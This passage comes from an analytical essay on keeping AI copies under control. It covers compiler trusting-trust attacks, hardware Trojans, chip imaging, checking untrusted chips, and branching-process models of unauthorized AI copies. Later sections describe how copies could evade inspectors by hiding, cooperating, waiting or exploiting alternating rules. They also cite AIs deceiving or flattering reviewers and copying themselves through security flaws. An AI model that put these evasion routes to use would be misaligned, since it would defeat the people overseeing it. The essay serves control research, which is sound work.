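The method worked on GCC, a large and widely used compiler. Wheeler used Intel's compiler as $T$, and the final result matched the original bit for bit. Wheeler also tested a small Lisp compiler and a deliberately corrupted version of it, and recognized the corruption by examining the differences. A small C compiler called tcc also produced a mismatch, but only because its output depended on values that its programmers had forgotten to set. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, and finding the cause in a large compiler can take a long time.

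### When a match could mislead

A match is strong evidence only if $T$ does not share the corruption. $T$ can be slow, buggy or even malicious, as long as this does not affect how it compiles $s$. For a corrupted $A$ to pass, $T$ would have to insert hidden code that led to exactly the same bits in $B_2$. The attacker would need to have corrupted $T$ beforehand so that it recognized $A$'s source.

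This gives defenders an unusual advantage. They can choose $T$ after the attacker has acted, repeat the test with several compilers, or write a new one in secret. Writing one is easier than it sounds, because $T$ only has to compile a single program and can be slow. Wheeler compares passing the test to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one, which seems right. Investigators can make it very unlikely that the compilers share a hidden change, but they usually can't prove that there isn't one.

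A corrupted operating system could also give the investigator a clean copy of $A$ while running a different one. To avoid this, the investigator can read the disk from another machine, or treat the whole operating system as part of the compiler and test everything together. The second option requires the source code for the operating system and the compiler.

Even a genuine match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source. Suppose an attacker adds malicious code to version 2 of a compiler's source and removes it from version 3. Someone who reviews only versions 1 and 3 will find nothing, although version 2 may have corrupted version 3 while compiling it. Wheeler therefore advises testing every release before using it to compile anything else.

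### Reproducible builds

A similar comparison can protect ordinary programs. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Many builds are not reproducible, often because the file records something trivial, such as the time of compilation or the name of the folder.

The software company Cygnus made several programming tools reproducible in the 1990s, but this became widely known only about 25 years later, according to *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025). The developers of Bitcoin Core, a program for using Bitcoin, made it reproducible in 2011 so that users could confirm nobody had altered it to steal their money. Tor Browser, which helps people browse anonymously, followed two years later.

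Reproducible builds would be useful for copy authority because many outsiders could confirm that the firmware on AI chips came from the published source. If somebody broke into the manufacturer's build server and swapped the firmware, the outsiders' hashes would not match the hash of the swapped version. Customers can't make this check when a company keeps the source private, as Google does for the firmware of its protected virtual machines.

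However, if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, they all get the same corrupted file and the hashes match. Other tools can cause the same problem. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) reports that an ordinary utility that only processes finished executables can sustain the whole attack.

Weights are much harder to reproduce than programs, because reproducing them would mean repeating the training. Their nearest equivalent to source code is the training data together with the training program. A match would also be less informative. Wheeler's method is useful because people can review source code more easily than an executable, but nobody can read an AI's training data and work out how the AI will behave. Reproducible builds can therefore help to show that the loading rule works as stated, but not that the master weights are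 safe.

### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Programmers can build a new compiler from almost nothing instead of testing an existing one. They could write a program of a few hundred bytes directly in machine code and check every byte by hand. This program would only turn typed digits into machine code. They could use it to build a slightly more convenient tool, use that tool to build a simple compiler, and continue until they had a full one. At each step they would read the source code of the next tool before compiling it.

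The small size of the starting program makes this practical. At one minute per byte, a person could check 400 bytes in less than seven hours. Checking a 30-megabyte compiler at the same speed would take 57 years without a break. Wheeler describes a related demonstration by tcc's original developer, in which a computer started with relatively little software, compiled the Linux operating system from source, and then ran it.

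This method does not need a second full compiler, but even someone who checks the first few hundred bytes by hand must trust the processor to run them correctly. Thompson warned that hidden changes become harder to detect at lower levels, and that one in a processor's microcode, its built-in low-level instructions, would be almost impossible to find.

### Alterations made in the factory

Thompson's attack could, in theory, work entirely in hardware. A corrupted chip inside a factory's equipment might alter the chips made there, including those that would control the next generation of equipment. In 2009, Wheeler considered this far less likely than the software version. Manufacturing equipment works at a much lower level than the designs it produces, so a hidden circuit would have trouble recognizing which chips to alter and how.

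An attacker who controls a chip factory can alter each batch during production, so the change does not need to copy itself. Most companies that design chips use an outside factory, called a foundry, partly because factories cost so much. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) cites a forecast that a production line for the smallest transistors would cost $20 billion by 2020. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification that relies on features built into AI chips.

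A malicious change to a chip, called a hardware Trojan, can be extremely small. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) extends work from 2013 on dopants, the impurities that give parts of a transistor their electrical properties. The researchers changed the dopants in existing transistors without adding any circuitry. The altered circuit looked normal on every wiring layer, so detailed optical inspection and comparison with a known good chip would tend to miss it. The researchers noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice.

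Yang and colleagues instead added an analog circuit, A2, which can be as small as a single logic gate. A simple gate uses about four transistors, and NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion. They manufactured a processor containing the circuit and ran a varied set of ordinary test programs, none of which triggered it. Their results suggest the defenses known at the time would not have detected it.

According to Yang and colleagues, investigators can find dopant changes by removing a chip's layers and imaging all of it with an electron microscope. Dopant changes are also more likely than A2 to show up in tests of the chip's behavior, because existing circuits leave little scope for a complicated trigger. A more elaborate trigger is harder to set off by accident but usually takes up more space on the chip, which is why A2's small size is worrying.

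### Comparing finished chips with their designs

The most direct way to check a chip is to look at it. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared chips from four manufacturing generations with their design files. Engineers label each generation with a length in nanometers (nm), and smaller numbers mean newer technology. The team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and lined up the images with the design. A program then checked the standard cells, small blocks that each perform a simple logical operation, against the design.

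Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains that the researchers could not add Trojans to chips they already had, so one of them altered the design files instead. The others searched for differences between the chips and the files without knowing where the changes were. Each chip had ten differences, of which four imitated an added cell and six imitated a replaced one.

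| Generation | Cells examined | Changes found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 |

Overall, the team found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Many false alarms came from dust and debris, and on the 28 nm chip a single speck could hide a whole row of cells. An analyst would have to examine 367 flagged cells on that chip to find the seven real changes, which is manageable.

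All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Puschner and colleagues suggested that a better microscope and better software might find them. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalyzed the same images and found that sharper images may not be enough. Some pairs of cells with different functions look the same in this kind of image, often because one outputs the opposite of the other. The 28 nm chip had five such pairs, the 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one each, and the 65 nm chip had none.

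Their improved method missed none of the original changes and gave fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But those changes did not target the look-alike pairs, as a knowledgeable attacker's would. When Dorschel and colleagues tested the most similar pairs, their method could not reliably tell the cells apart. A detection rate for randomly chosen changes is therefore a poor guide to how well imaging would detect a deliberate attack.

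Designers can avoid the problem by leaving look-alike cells out of important chips. Dorschel and colleagues expect this to have very little effect on a chip's area or speed, so it seems well worth doing for a chip that enforces copy authority. It helps against someone who swaps one standard cell for another, perhaps by tampering with the design files on their way to production. A malicious factory could also change the dopants or the manufacturing process. Dorschel and colleagues write that "no practical defenses are feasible" against an attacker with essentially unlimited control.

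### Imaging an AI chip

Leading AI chips are much larger than the test chips and several generations newer. The examined part of the 28 nm chip covered 0.96 square millimeters and took 36 hours to photograph. At that rate, a large GPU of about 800 square millimeters would take one microscope nearly three and a half years. Smaller transistors would probably slow this down, though several microscopes could share the work.

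A FlexHEG chip's guarantee processor would be much easier to inspect. If it took up 1/192 of the area of that GPU, matching the fraction of computing power that Petrie and Aarne suggest, one microscope could photograph it in about a week. This is another reason to keep the guarantee processor small and separate. But inspectors would also have to check its connections to the rest of the device, since it can't enforce the rules if data can go around it.

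Imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors need other methods for chips that people will use. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes electrical screening, which compares measurements from many chips and flags the unusual chips. Screening is worse than imaging at locating a change, and it may need large samples to limit false alarms. The effect of a single added gate may also be too small to stand out. If the factory has altered every chip, the altered chips will look normal unless inspectors have a trustworthy chip for comparison.

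Before sending a chip to the factory, designers can try to make it hard to alter. In a 2025 paper, *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totaling 23 designers tried to secure chip layouts for a 7 nm process while three experts looked for ways to insert Trojans. Even the best-protected layouts still had weaknesses the experts could exploit.

### Sampling, splitting and duplicating production

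Imaging a chip is slow and destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample. Their chance of finding a change depends on how it was made. Factories print a chip's patterns with masks, a kind of stencil used for a whole production run. If an attacker alters a mask, every chip made with it has the same change, and careful imaging of a single chip could reveal it. Altering only a few chips is harder, but sampling is much less likely to catch the change.

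Aarne and Petrie's plan to sample one device in 1,000 also depends on how good the tests are. If the tests recognized an altered device only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices would fall from 63% to

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{0.5}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx 39\%.$$

If the alteration used only cells that look alike under the microscope, imaging would not detect it no matter how many chips inspectors destroyed. Inspectors should therefore combine sampling with direct observation of the factories, which Scher and Thiergart consider highly feasible within a year.

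Another approach is to prevent any one factory from making the whole system. Garg's *Inspiring trust in outsourced integrated circuit fabrication* describes pairing a chip from an untrusted advanced foundry with one from a trusted but less advanced foundry. Designers can use this split to hide part of the circuit's function, so the untrusted foundry knows less about where a change would be useful.

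Petrie and Aarne want outsiders to be able to audit the guarantee processor, but Yang and colleagues note that a public specification also helps an attacker find where to interfere. For copy authority, publishing the design is probably still better, because secrecy would require everyone else to trust the designers. A rival state would be very unlikely to accept a chip if its own experts could not examine how it works.

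Two foundries could also make the same chip independently, and a trusted device could raise an alarm whenever their outputs differed. Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2016), in *Verifiable ASICs*, object that this gives no assurance if the foundries collude. They counted only 13 top-end foundries in five countries, and had heard that only four could make chips at 14 nm or smaller. Duplication also would not reveal a flaw in the shared design, since two honest foundries would both reproduce it.

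### Old chips that check new ones

Wahby and colleagues propose using a slow, trusted chip to check the work of a fast, untrusted one. The trusted chip could come from an older domestic factory, or it could be an existing processor made before hardware Trojans were a concern. But it may be far slower than the chip it checks. India's most advanced factory at the time, for example, used 800 nm technology, about 25 years behind the leaders, and its chips were roughly 100 million times worse when measured by area multiplied by energy use. If such a chip had to repeat every calculation, there would be little point in having the fast one.

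Fortunately, checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A method called Freivalds' algorithm shows this for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work of running an AI. Suppose an untrusted chip multiplies two matrices $M$ and $N$ and returns the answer $Q$. The trusted chip picks a random list of zeros and ones, $r$, and tests whether

$$M(Nr) = Qr.$$

For example, let

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad N = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad Q = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

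The last entry of $Q$ is wrong and should be 50. With $r = (1, 1)$, the left side is $(41, 93)$ and the right side is $(41, 94)$, so the trusted chip detects the error. With $r = (1, 0)$, both sides are $(19, 43)$, so the chip misses the error. A wrong answer passes each test with a probability of at most one half, so the probability that it passes 20 independent tests is less than one in a million.

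Multiplying two matrices with 8,192 rows and columns by the ordinary method takes about 550 billion multiplications. Twenty tests take about 4 billion, or 137 times fewer. The untrusted chip must not have access to $r$ before it returns its answer, because it could then produce an error that passes. The test also requires exact arithmetic, but AI chips usually round their results, so a practical system would need to use whole numbers or allow for rounding.

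### Proving a longer calculation

An AI also does work other than multiplying matrices. Wahby and colleagues designed a system called Zebra for longer calculations made up of additions and multiplications. The untrusted chip returns a result with a proof, and the trusted chip sends it random challenges about each layer of the calculation. The responses must be consistent with one another, with the input and with the result. If the result is wrong, they almost certainly won't be.

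Producing the proof takes much more work than the calculation itself. In earlier systems of this type, it took at least 100,000 times as much, and usually more than 10 million times as much. Zebra can still be worthwhile because the gap between old and new chips is so large. In models and simulations, it did about two or three times better than running everything on the trusted chip when the untrusted chip was more than a decade more advanced and the calculation had at least tens of thousands of suitable operations. Zebra also requires someone to deliver a hard drive of prepared data to the operator from time to time.

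These results are an encouraging demonstration, but they are far from a way to run a large AI. Comparisons, such as the one ReLU uses to replace negative numbers with zero, are awkward to express as additions and multiplications. The trusted chip could do these steps itself and use Freivalds' algorithm to check the matrix multiplications, but it would then have to handle a lot of data.

Checking the signature on the master weights is a much easier job for an old chip. At 100 MB per second, it could hash a 100 GB file in about 17 minutes without newer hardware. It could then check that the fast chip's answers came from those weights.

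However, a correct answer does not show that the fast chip did nothing else. It could answer every question from the approved AI correctly and still run an altered AI when idle. Wahby and colleagues assume that the untrusted chip can communicate only with the trusted one, which would make it hard for the altered AI to affect anything outside. But an operator who wanted to run unauthorized copies could add another connection. Copy authority would still need a sealed enclosure, or inspectors, to keep the two chips together.

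### The need for an independent checker

All these methods compare two things that should match. If the same attacker controls both, they will match whether or not anything is wrong, and repeating the comparison will not help.

| Method | What the attacker must not control | How the attacker could pass if they did |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse double-compiling | The other compiler | It inserts the same hidden code |
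| Reproducible builds | At least one rebuilder's tools | Everyone gets the same corrupted file |
| Starting from a tiny program | The processor that runs it | The processor alters the next tool |
| Chip imaging | The microscope, its software and the reference design | The images match the altered design |
| Two foundries | One foundry and the device that compares outputs | Both chips give the same wrong answer |
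| Old chip checking a new one | The old chip | It accepts a false proof |

One independent checker can be enough to expose a change, even if the attacker controls all the others, but someone then has to investigate the disagreement. If nine laboratories approve a chip and one reports an alteration, that laboratory could be the only honest one, or dust on its sample could have caused a false result. To find out, investigators need access to the chip and the design, and the authority to stop production while they work.

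It can also be hard to tell whether checkers are independent. Two compilers with different names may share code from the same ancestor. Two rival foundries may rely on the same supplier for design software or manufacturing equipment. The most advanced foundries, for example, get the machines that print the finest patterns from the same supplier. An AI civilization with no outsiders would have the same difficulty with everything it used.

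Independence is probably easiest to arrange in advance. Old processors, compilers and measuring instruments are useful because an attacker would have had to corrupt them before knowing what anyone would use them to check. A holder of copy authority could store such equipment now, in several places and under different owners, along with printed copies of the designs and source code. The supply would be limited and the machines would wear out, so their owners would have to use them to check replacements while the old machines still worked.

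## Evolutionary models: how many unauthorized copies can be tolerated

Even careful inspection will miss some altered chips, and unauthorized copies could run on them. A holder of copy authority therefore needs to know how many such copies it can tolerate. The number depends mainly on how fast the copies multiply before somebody removes them, and on whether they change as they multiply.

### A tree of self-designed programs

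In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) models a population of AIs that design their own successors. Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, but an AI could design a successor that has little in common with itself. Harris therefore places all possible programs on an infinite tree with one root program. Each program branches into its possible successors, and no line of descent returns to an earlier program.

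If $y_n(t)$ is the amount of program $n$ in generation $t$, the next generation is

$$y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm}\, f_m\, y_m(t).$$

Here $Q_{nm}$ is the probability that a successor produced by program $m$ is program $n$. The fitness $f_m$ is the amount of computing power that people allocate to $m$'s descendants. Although people cannot choose which successors a program will design, they can decide whether to run them, at least while they control the hardware.

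Fitness can fall in this model, since a program may design a worse successor, which may design a worse one still. A program's long-run success depends on its whole lineage. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B and all its descendants have fitness 2. A's lineage is larger after one generation, by 3 to 2, but B's is larger after ten generations, by 1,024 to 3. Harris calls the long-run growth factor per generation the lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. Lineages with a lower exponent than the population as a whole eventually shrink to a negligible share of it.

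### What locked copies guarantee

Harris proves a stronger result by also assuming that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance, $\eta$, of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the program that produced it and produces only copies of itself. Under these assumptions, average fitness converges to the highest level that reachable programs can attain or approach, and locked copies take over the population.

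For example, let $\eta$ be 1% and the highest reachable fitness be 2. Eventually some program has a fitness above 1.99, and its locked copies multiply by more than 1.99 in each generation. Unlocked programs lose at least 1% of their offspring to locked copies, so they can multiply by at most $0.99 \times 2 = 1.98$. The locked copies therefore come to outnumber them, even if the unlocked programs are better designers. The proof fails if fitness has no limit, because new programs can keep outgrowing older locked copies while producing many failures.

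A locked copy is much like an instance of the master weights in the germline arrangement. For a population in which most copying is exact, the theorem is less reassuring than it may seem, because the copies that take over are those of the fittest reachable programs, approved or not. Exact copying makes alterations rarer, but it also preserves those that occur. For example, if the master weights had fitness 1.9 and an altered AI had fitness 2, the altered AI would grow from one in a million to half the population in about 270 generations, even if both were copied exactly.

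*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) likewise finds that natural selection can be extremely slow when the better-adapted lineage starts out rare. AIs that generate and select their own variants can adapt much faster.

Copy authority works by lowering an altered AI's fitness. If no machine runs the altered AI, its fitness is zero and it has no descendants. If a few machines run it, its fitness may still be lower than that of the master weights, in which case its share of the population falls toward zero. But Harris's theorem is about shares, and a small share of a very large population can be many copies.

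The model also matters for deciding which AIs get signatures. Harris considers a case where fitness is the sum of an AI's real capability and its success at deceiving human evaluators. If the two evolve independently and the same assumptions hold, both rise to their highest reachable levels. Reviewers who signed whichever candidate impressed them most would therefore select partly for skill at deceiving them. Harris suggests relying on objective tests, though AIs could still learn to game them. *Evolving Deception* (2026) gives some experimental support. In 50 scenarios with six AI agents, agents that improved themselves under competition drifted toward deception even where honest strategies could have worked.

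### Natural selection or domestication?

Harris's equations apply no matter who does the selecting. Whether selection would make AIs dangerous is a separate dispute. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AIs are likely to meet all three, since companies adapt them for different purposes, build new versions from old ones, and copy what succeeds.

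Hendrycks then argues that selection tends to favor selfishness, meaning behavior that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it. An AI instructed never to break the law has fewer options than one instructed not to get caught breaking it, so the second will generally do better and more companies will copy it. This selection pressure is strongest when AIs adapt quickly, differ widely and face intense competition.

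Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too, and breeders have made many of them meek and obedient. They think the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. As long as people decide which AIs to develop and release, AIs are domesticated, and selfish ones have no automatic advantage. They add that domesticated AIs can still be dangerous, since people have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for killing.

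Hendrycks partly anticipated this reply, arguing that competition limits what breeders can choose because a company that selects against selfishness may lose to one that does not. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, which became safer under competition because passengers and regulators demanded it, but they acknowledge that AI has many more uses and that engineers understand it less well. The comparison also seems weaker for deception, because plane crashes are widely reported while a deceptive AI may look like a good product. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is more optimistic and argues that selection for usefulness makes AIs submissive, even sycophantic. This is only partly reassuring, because an AI could get signed by flattering the reviewers.

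Exact copying strengthens the domestication side. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection because the viruses multiply without varying. An AI population running only the master weights would be similar, except that its instances could still differ in their instructions and memories. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), researchers started with 20 agents whose instructions were altered versions of a single prompt, and replaced any that went bankrupt. The agents evolved undesirable traits that nobody had directly rewarded.

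The dispute continued in the journal *PNAS* with *Reply to Boudry*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even supervised breeding can go wrong, because breeders can test only an AI's behavior and may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AIs exploited security flaws to copy themselves without authorization. Their original paper distinguished "breeder" from "ecosystem" scenarios, which Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, equates with domesticated and feral AI. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, the paper also warned that any imperfect control of reproduction will select for traits that help AIs escape it. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) agrees that the danger deserves attention but considers it further off than Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest.

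The two sides hold fairly similar views on unauthorized copies. Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs that reproduced without supervision and competed for resources could be very dangerous, and by their definition an unauthorized copy that copies itself is already feral. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem without something to measure. One natural measure is the number of further copies each unauthorized copy makes.

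### When an outbreak dies out

Let $R$ be the average number of further copies that an unauthorized copy makes before somebody removes it. One leaked copy makes $R$ copies on average, those make $R^2$, and so on. If $R$ is below 1, the expected size of the whole outbreak, including the first copy, is

$$1 + R + R^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-R}.$$

This is 2 copies for $R = 0.5$ and 10 for $R = 0.9$. For $R = 1.1$ the sum has no limit.

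$R$ depends heavily on the speed of detection. Suppose an unauthorized copy copies itself once every ten days on average, and inspectors take $T$ days on average to remove it. Then $R = T/10$, so taking two days longer to remove each copy can raise $R$ from 0.9 to 1.1.

New copies will also keep leaking. If $F$ copies leak each day, each one starts an outbreak of $1/(1-R)$ copies on average, and each copy lasts $T$ days. The number running at any time therefore settles around

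$$U = \frac{F\,T}{1-R}.$$

The last column of the table uses this formula to show how many leaks a day are tolerable if the average number of copies running must stay at or below 1,000.

| Days until removal | $R$ | Average outbreak | Tolerable leaks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 copies | 900 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 copies | 100 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 copies | 11 |
| 11 | 1.1 | No limit | None |

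Cutting the removal time from nine days to one lets the guard leak about 80 times as often for the same result.

Averages can mislead, however. If copying and removal happen at random times but at constant rates, more than half of all outbreaks at $R = 0.9$ end with the first copy, while about one in 50 exceeds 100 copies. When $R$ is above 1, an outbreak can still die out by luck. The next event in a copy's life is its removal with probability $1/(1+R)$ and a further copy with probability $R/(1+R)$. In the second case there are two lineages, and both have to die out. The probability $q$ that a lineage dies out therefore satisfies

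$$q = \frac{1}{1+R} + \frac{R}{1+R}\,q^2,$$

which gives $q = 1/R$ when $R$ is above 1. At $R = 1.1$, about 91% of leaks come to nothing. An inspector who had seen a few of them fizzle out might conclude that enforcement was working, but after ten leaks the chance that at least one grows without limit is 61%.

Leaks also become more frequent as the approved population grows. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, models this with

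$$H_{t+1} = aH_t, \qquad U_{t+1} = bU_t + cH_t,$$

where $H$ is the number of authorized AIs, $U$ the number of unauthorized ones, $a$ and $b$ their growth factors, and $c$ the number of unauthorized copies that each authorized AI produces per generation. With $a$ above 1 and $b$ below 1, the ratio $U/H$ settles at $c/(a-b)$. If the approved population doubles every generation, $b$ is 0.9 and $c$ is 0.0011, there will be about one unauthorized copy for every 1,000 approved instances. A million approved instances then come with 1,000 unauthorized copies, and ten generations later a billion come with a million. Every unauthorized lineage still dies out.

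A constant share of altered AIs might be acceptable if the main worry is that they will outvote or outcompete the others. It is much less acceptable if a few thousand of them could do serious harm together. In that case, the leak rate per instance has to fall as the population grows.

### A leak that finds its own hardware

Suppose one guard leaks 100 copies a day, but inspectors remove each copy after five days on average. The number of unauthorized copies levels off at about 1,000. A second guard leaks only one copy a year, but that copy reaches chips outside the scheme, where inspectors need 100 days to find each copy. $R$ is then 10, so the copy's lineage has a 90% chance of surviving, and its expected size passes a million in about five months if there is enough hardware.

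The first guard is better only if the copies it lets through rarely reach such hardware. It allows 73,000 copies a year, including those made by other copies. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching such hardware, the chance of starting a runaway lineage is about 6% a year. If the chance is one in 10,000, a runaway lineage is almost certain within the year. Cadotte draws a similar comparison with pathogens that spread poorly in a new host but get repeated chances to adapt to it. Finding the chips outside the scheme may therefore help more than slightly improving an already decent signature check.

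Unauthorized copies can also adapt to the inspectors. At $R = 0.9$, a variant that takes 20% longer to detect has $R = 1.08$ and can spread, while at $R = 0.5$ a variant would have to survive more than twice as long to spread. A low $R$ also gives selection fewer generations to act. About 5% of outbreaks reach a tenth generation at $R = 0.9$, compared with 0.05% at $R = 0.5$. Enforcement should therefore aim for an $R$ well below 1, especially because an AI that deliberately designed a better-hidden successor might need only one generation.

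### Copies that cooperate, hide or wait

These calculations treat lineages as independent, and Harris does not model communication between AIs. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) assumes that instances of the same lineage act independently, but acknowledges that real ones may coordinate. Copies with the same weights might coordinate more easily than unrelated agents, since each could work out what the others were likely to do.

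Cadotte shows how much cooperation can matter. One lineage might supply stolen credentials while another supplies computing power. In the example, each lineage multiplies in every generation by

$$0.75 + 0.75\,\frac{x}{1+x},$$

where $x$ is the size of the other lineage, which one could count in thousands of copies. Alone, a lineage shrinks by a quarter each generation. If two lineages start at size 1, their combined size grows from 2 to about 128 in 15 generations. Yet if both start at or below 0.25, both die out. Inspectors who tested each lineage separately would find $R = 0.75$ and conclude that they were safe. Keeping the numbers low gives some protection here, which is a reason to limit leaks even when every known outbreak is dying out.

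Hidden copies distort the measurement of $R$, because inspectors can measure removal times only for the copies they find. If they take five days to remove each of 99 copies and never find the hundredth, their records still show an average of five days. They could test their searches by planting harmless copies and counting how many they find.

Waiting is harder to deal with, because inspectors can remove only a limited number of copies a day. In the example with 100 leaks a day and about 1,000 copies running, inspectors remove 200 copies a day. Suppose they could remove at most 300. Since each copy makes 0.1 copies a day, a population of 2,000 would add 200 copies a day, which together with the 100 leaks would use up the inspectors' entire capacity. If somewhat more than 1,000 dormant copies became active on the same day, the population would pass 2,000 and keep growing, even though every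 earlier outbreak had died out.

Even changing the inspection strategy can backfire. Cadotte gives an example in which either of two sets of rules would eliminate a population, but alternating between them makes it double every generation. This could happen if copies moved between two cloud providers. Under the first set, each copy at provider A leaves two at provider B, and copies at B leave none. The second set reverses the providers. Keeping either set in place ends the outbreak within two generations, but inspectors who switch every generation always arrive at the provider the copies have just left.

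## When the AI civilization runs the hardware, the factories and the keys

Switching inspection strategies helps only if the inspectors are trying to find unauthorized copies. In a civilization that consisted mostly of AIs, the inspectors, chip designers, factory managers and holders of the signing key would also be AIs, and any of them might come to prefer an altered AI to the approved one.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the fullest account of how such a civilization might still keep itself from changing. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and argues that an institution run by AGIs could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The paper says much more about whether such an institution is feasible than about whether anyone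 would build one.

### An institution that checks itself

The institution would store its values as whole minds and keep copies in many places so that no local disaster could destroy them all. Error correction would repair damaged copies. Signed master weights fit this plan because a hash reveals any change to the file.

Finnveden and colleagues point out that error correction keeps data intact and programs running as written, but does not prevent changes that come from a program working properly. An AI that manages a port for ten years has to learn about ships, customers and storms, and its values may be mixed up with everything else it learns, as they seem to be in humans.

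Their main remedy is to give less power to AIs that have been learning for a long time. The institution would often reset an AI to a thoroughly tested state. If a job required years of experience, less experienced AIs would supervise and repeatedly test the AI doing it. For an important decision, the institution could start several copies of the original AI, give each a different summary of the situation, and let them discuss it.

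Majority votes would correct random errors. If each of 11 copies independently makes a mistake 10% of the time, a majority will be wrong at once only about 0.03% of the time. However, voting can't correct a mistake that all 11 share, such as one in the weights they started from.

Finnveden and colleagues consider whether something like a computer virus could evolve in this population without anyone designing it. They think the institution could make this very improbable. Error correction would remove nearly all copying errors, resets would remove much of the variation from different experiences, and the supervisors could notice any fault that copied itself. These safeguards are close to the germline arrangement, with AIs doing the policing.

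Finnveden and colleagues argue that nobody could overthrow the institution. They assume that it already dominates the world militarily and economically, and that it can produce any number of "stably-aligned" agents, which keep its goals and would run the army, the energy supply and the surveillance. Many human governments have fallen because soldiers or security forces joined a coup or allowed it to succeed, but this institution would have no disloyal soldiers. The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it shows only that reliable enforcers could hold off everyone else. Whether the enforcers are reliable depends on the resets, tests and supervision.

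The three consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid and the argument about keeping AIs aligned less certain, because they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to. In the extreme case, it could stop technological progress and philosophical inquiry so that its AIs never faced an unfamiliar question.

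### Limits on reproduction that AIs enforce themselves

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, arrive at a similar arrangement while asking how humans could live alongside AIs that have moral claims. They imagine a machine that lets people turn garden debris into a baby every few minutes. Societies would surely restrict its use, because it would otherwise bankrupt any welfare system. Similar restrictions on AIs therefore need not be unfair discrimination.

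They suggest that a prospective parent could post a bond large enough to meet the offspring's needs, or that the authorities could issue a fixed quota of permits. Someone who made exact duplicates might also have to share a single vote with them. If an AI made 999 copies of itself, each of the thousand would have a thousandth of a vote, which would remove the political reason for copying. A chip that required a license for each instance could enforce the quota.

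The harder problem is keeping these rules in force once AIs greatly outnumber humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of AIs that live well and want to uphold the rules, including when they design later generations. These AIs would then enforce rules that restrict their own reproduction.

### The regress argument

A skeptic could object to both plans as follows:

1. Some mechanism carries out every check.
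2. Members of the population build and maintain every mechanism.
3. A mechanism lasts only as long as the members who build and maintain it keep it working.
4. Therefore, no mechanism holds against a change that enough members want.

Premise 1 is true, because mathematics by itself does not stop anyone from running an AI. But some mechanisms rely on facts that no majority can change. If a signature scheme is secure, even a billion AIs that want to forge a signature can't. They would have to get the key from its holders or replace the machines that require a signature.

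Premise 2 is false today. People still decide which designs to manufacture, and they still attend the signing ceremonies. But AI already contributes to the circuits and code that a signature check depends on. Google announced in 2024 that its AlphaChip system had helped lay out every generation of its AI chips since 2020. In 2025 it said that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves programs, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future chip. The same year, AI systems found and repaired flaws in widely used open-source software without human help in a contest held by DARPA, a US military research agency, though the organizers had planted most of them. By late 2026, Claude models had found new results on lattice cryptography, and a hacker had used AI to find the PlayStation 5 flaw that Sony bought.

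AIs would take over the hardware, factories and keys gradually, as they took on the work of running them and older equipment wore out. Suppose people stored 1,000 trustworthy old processors for checking new ones, and 10% of those still working failed each year. After 44 years, about ten would be left. Those 44 years might be enough for a careful handover to new equipment, but they are very short for an institution meant to last millions of years.

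Premise 3 has exceptions too. A boot ROM needs no maintenance and rejects unsigned software for as long as the chip works, regardless of what anyone wants later. The members can still stop using the chip, so permanent parts delay a change but do not prevent it.

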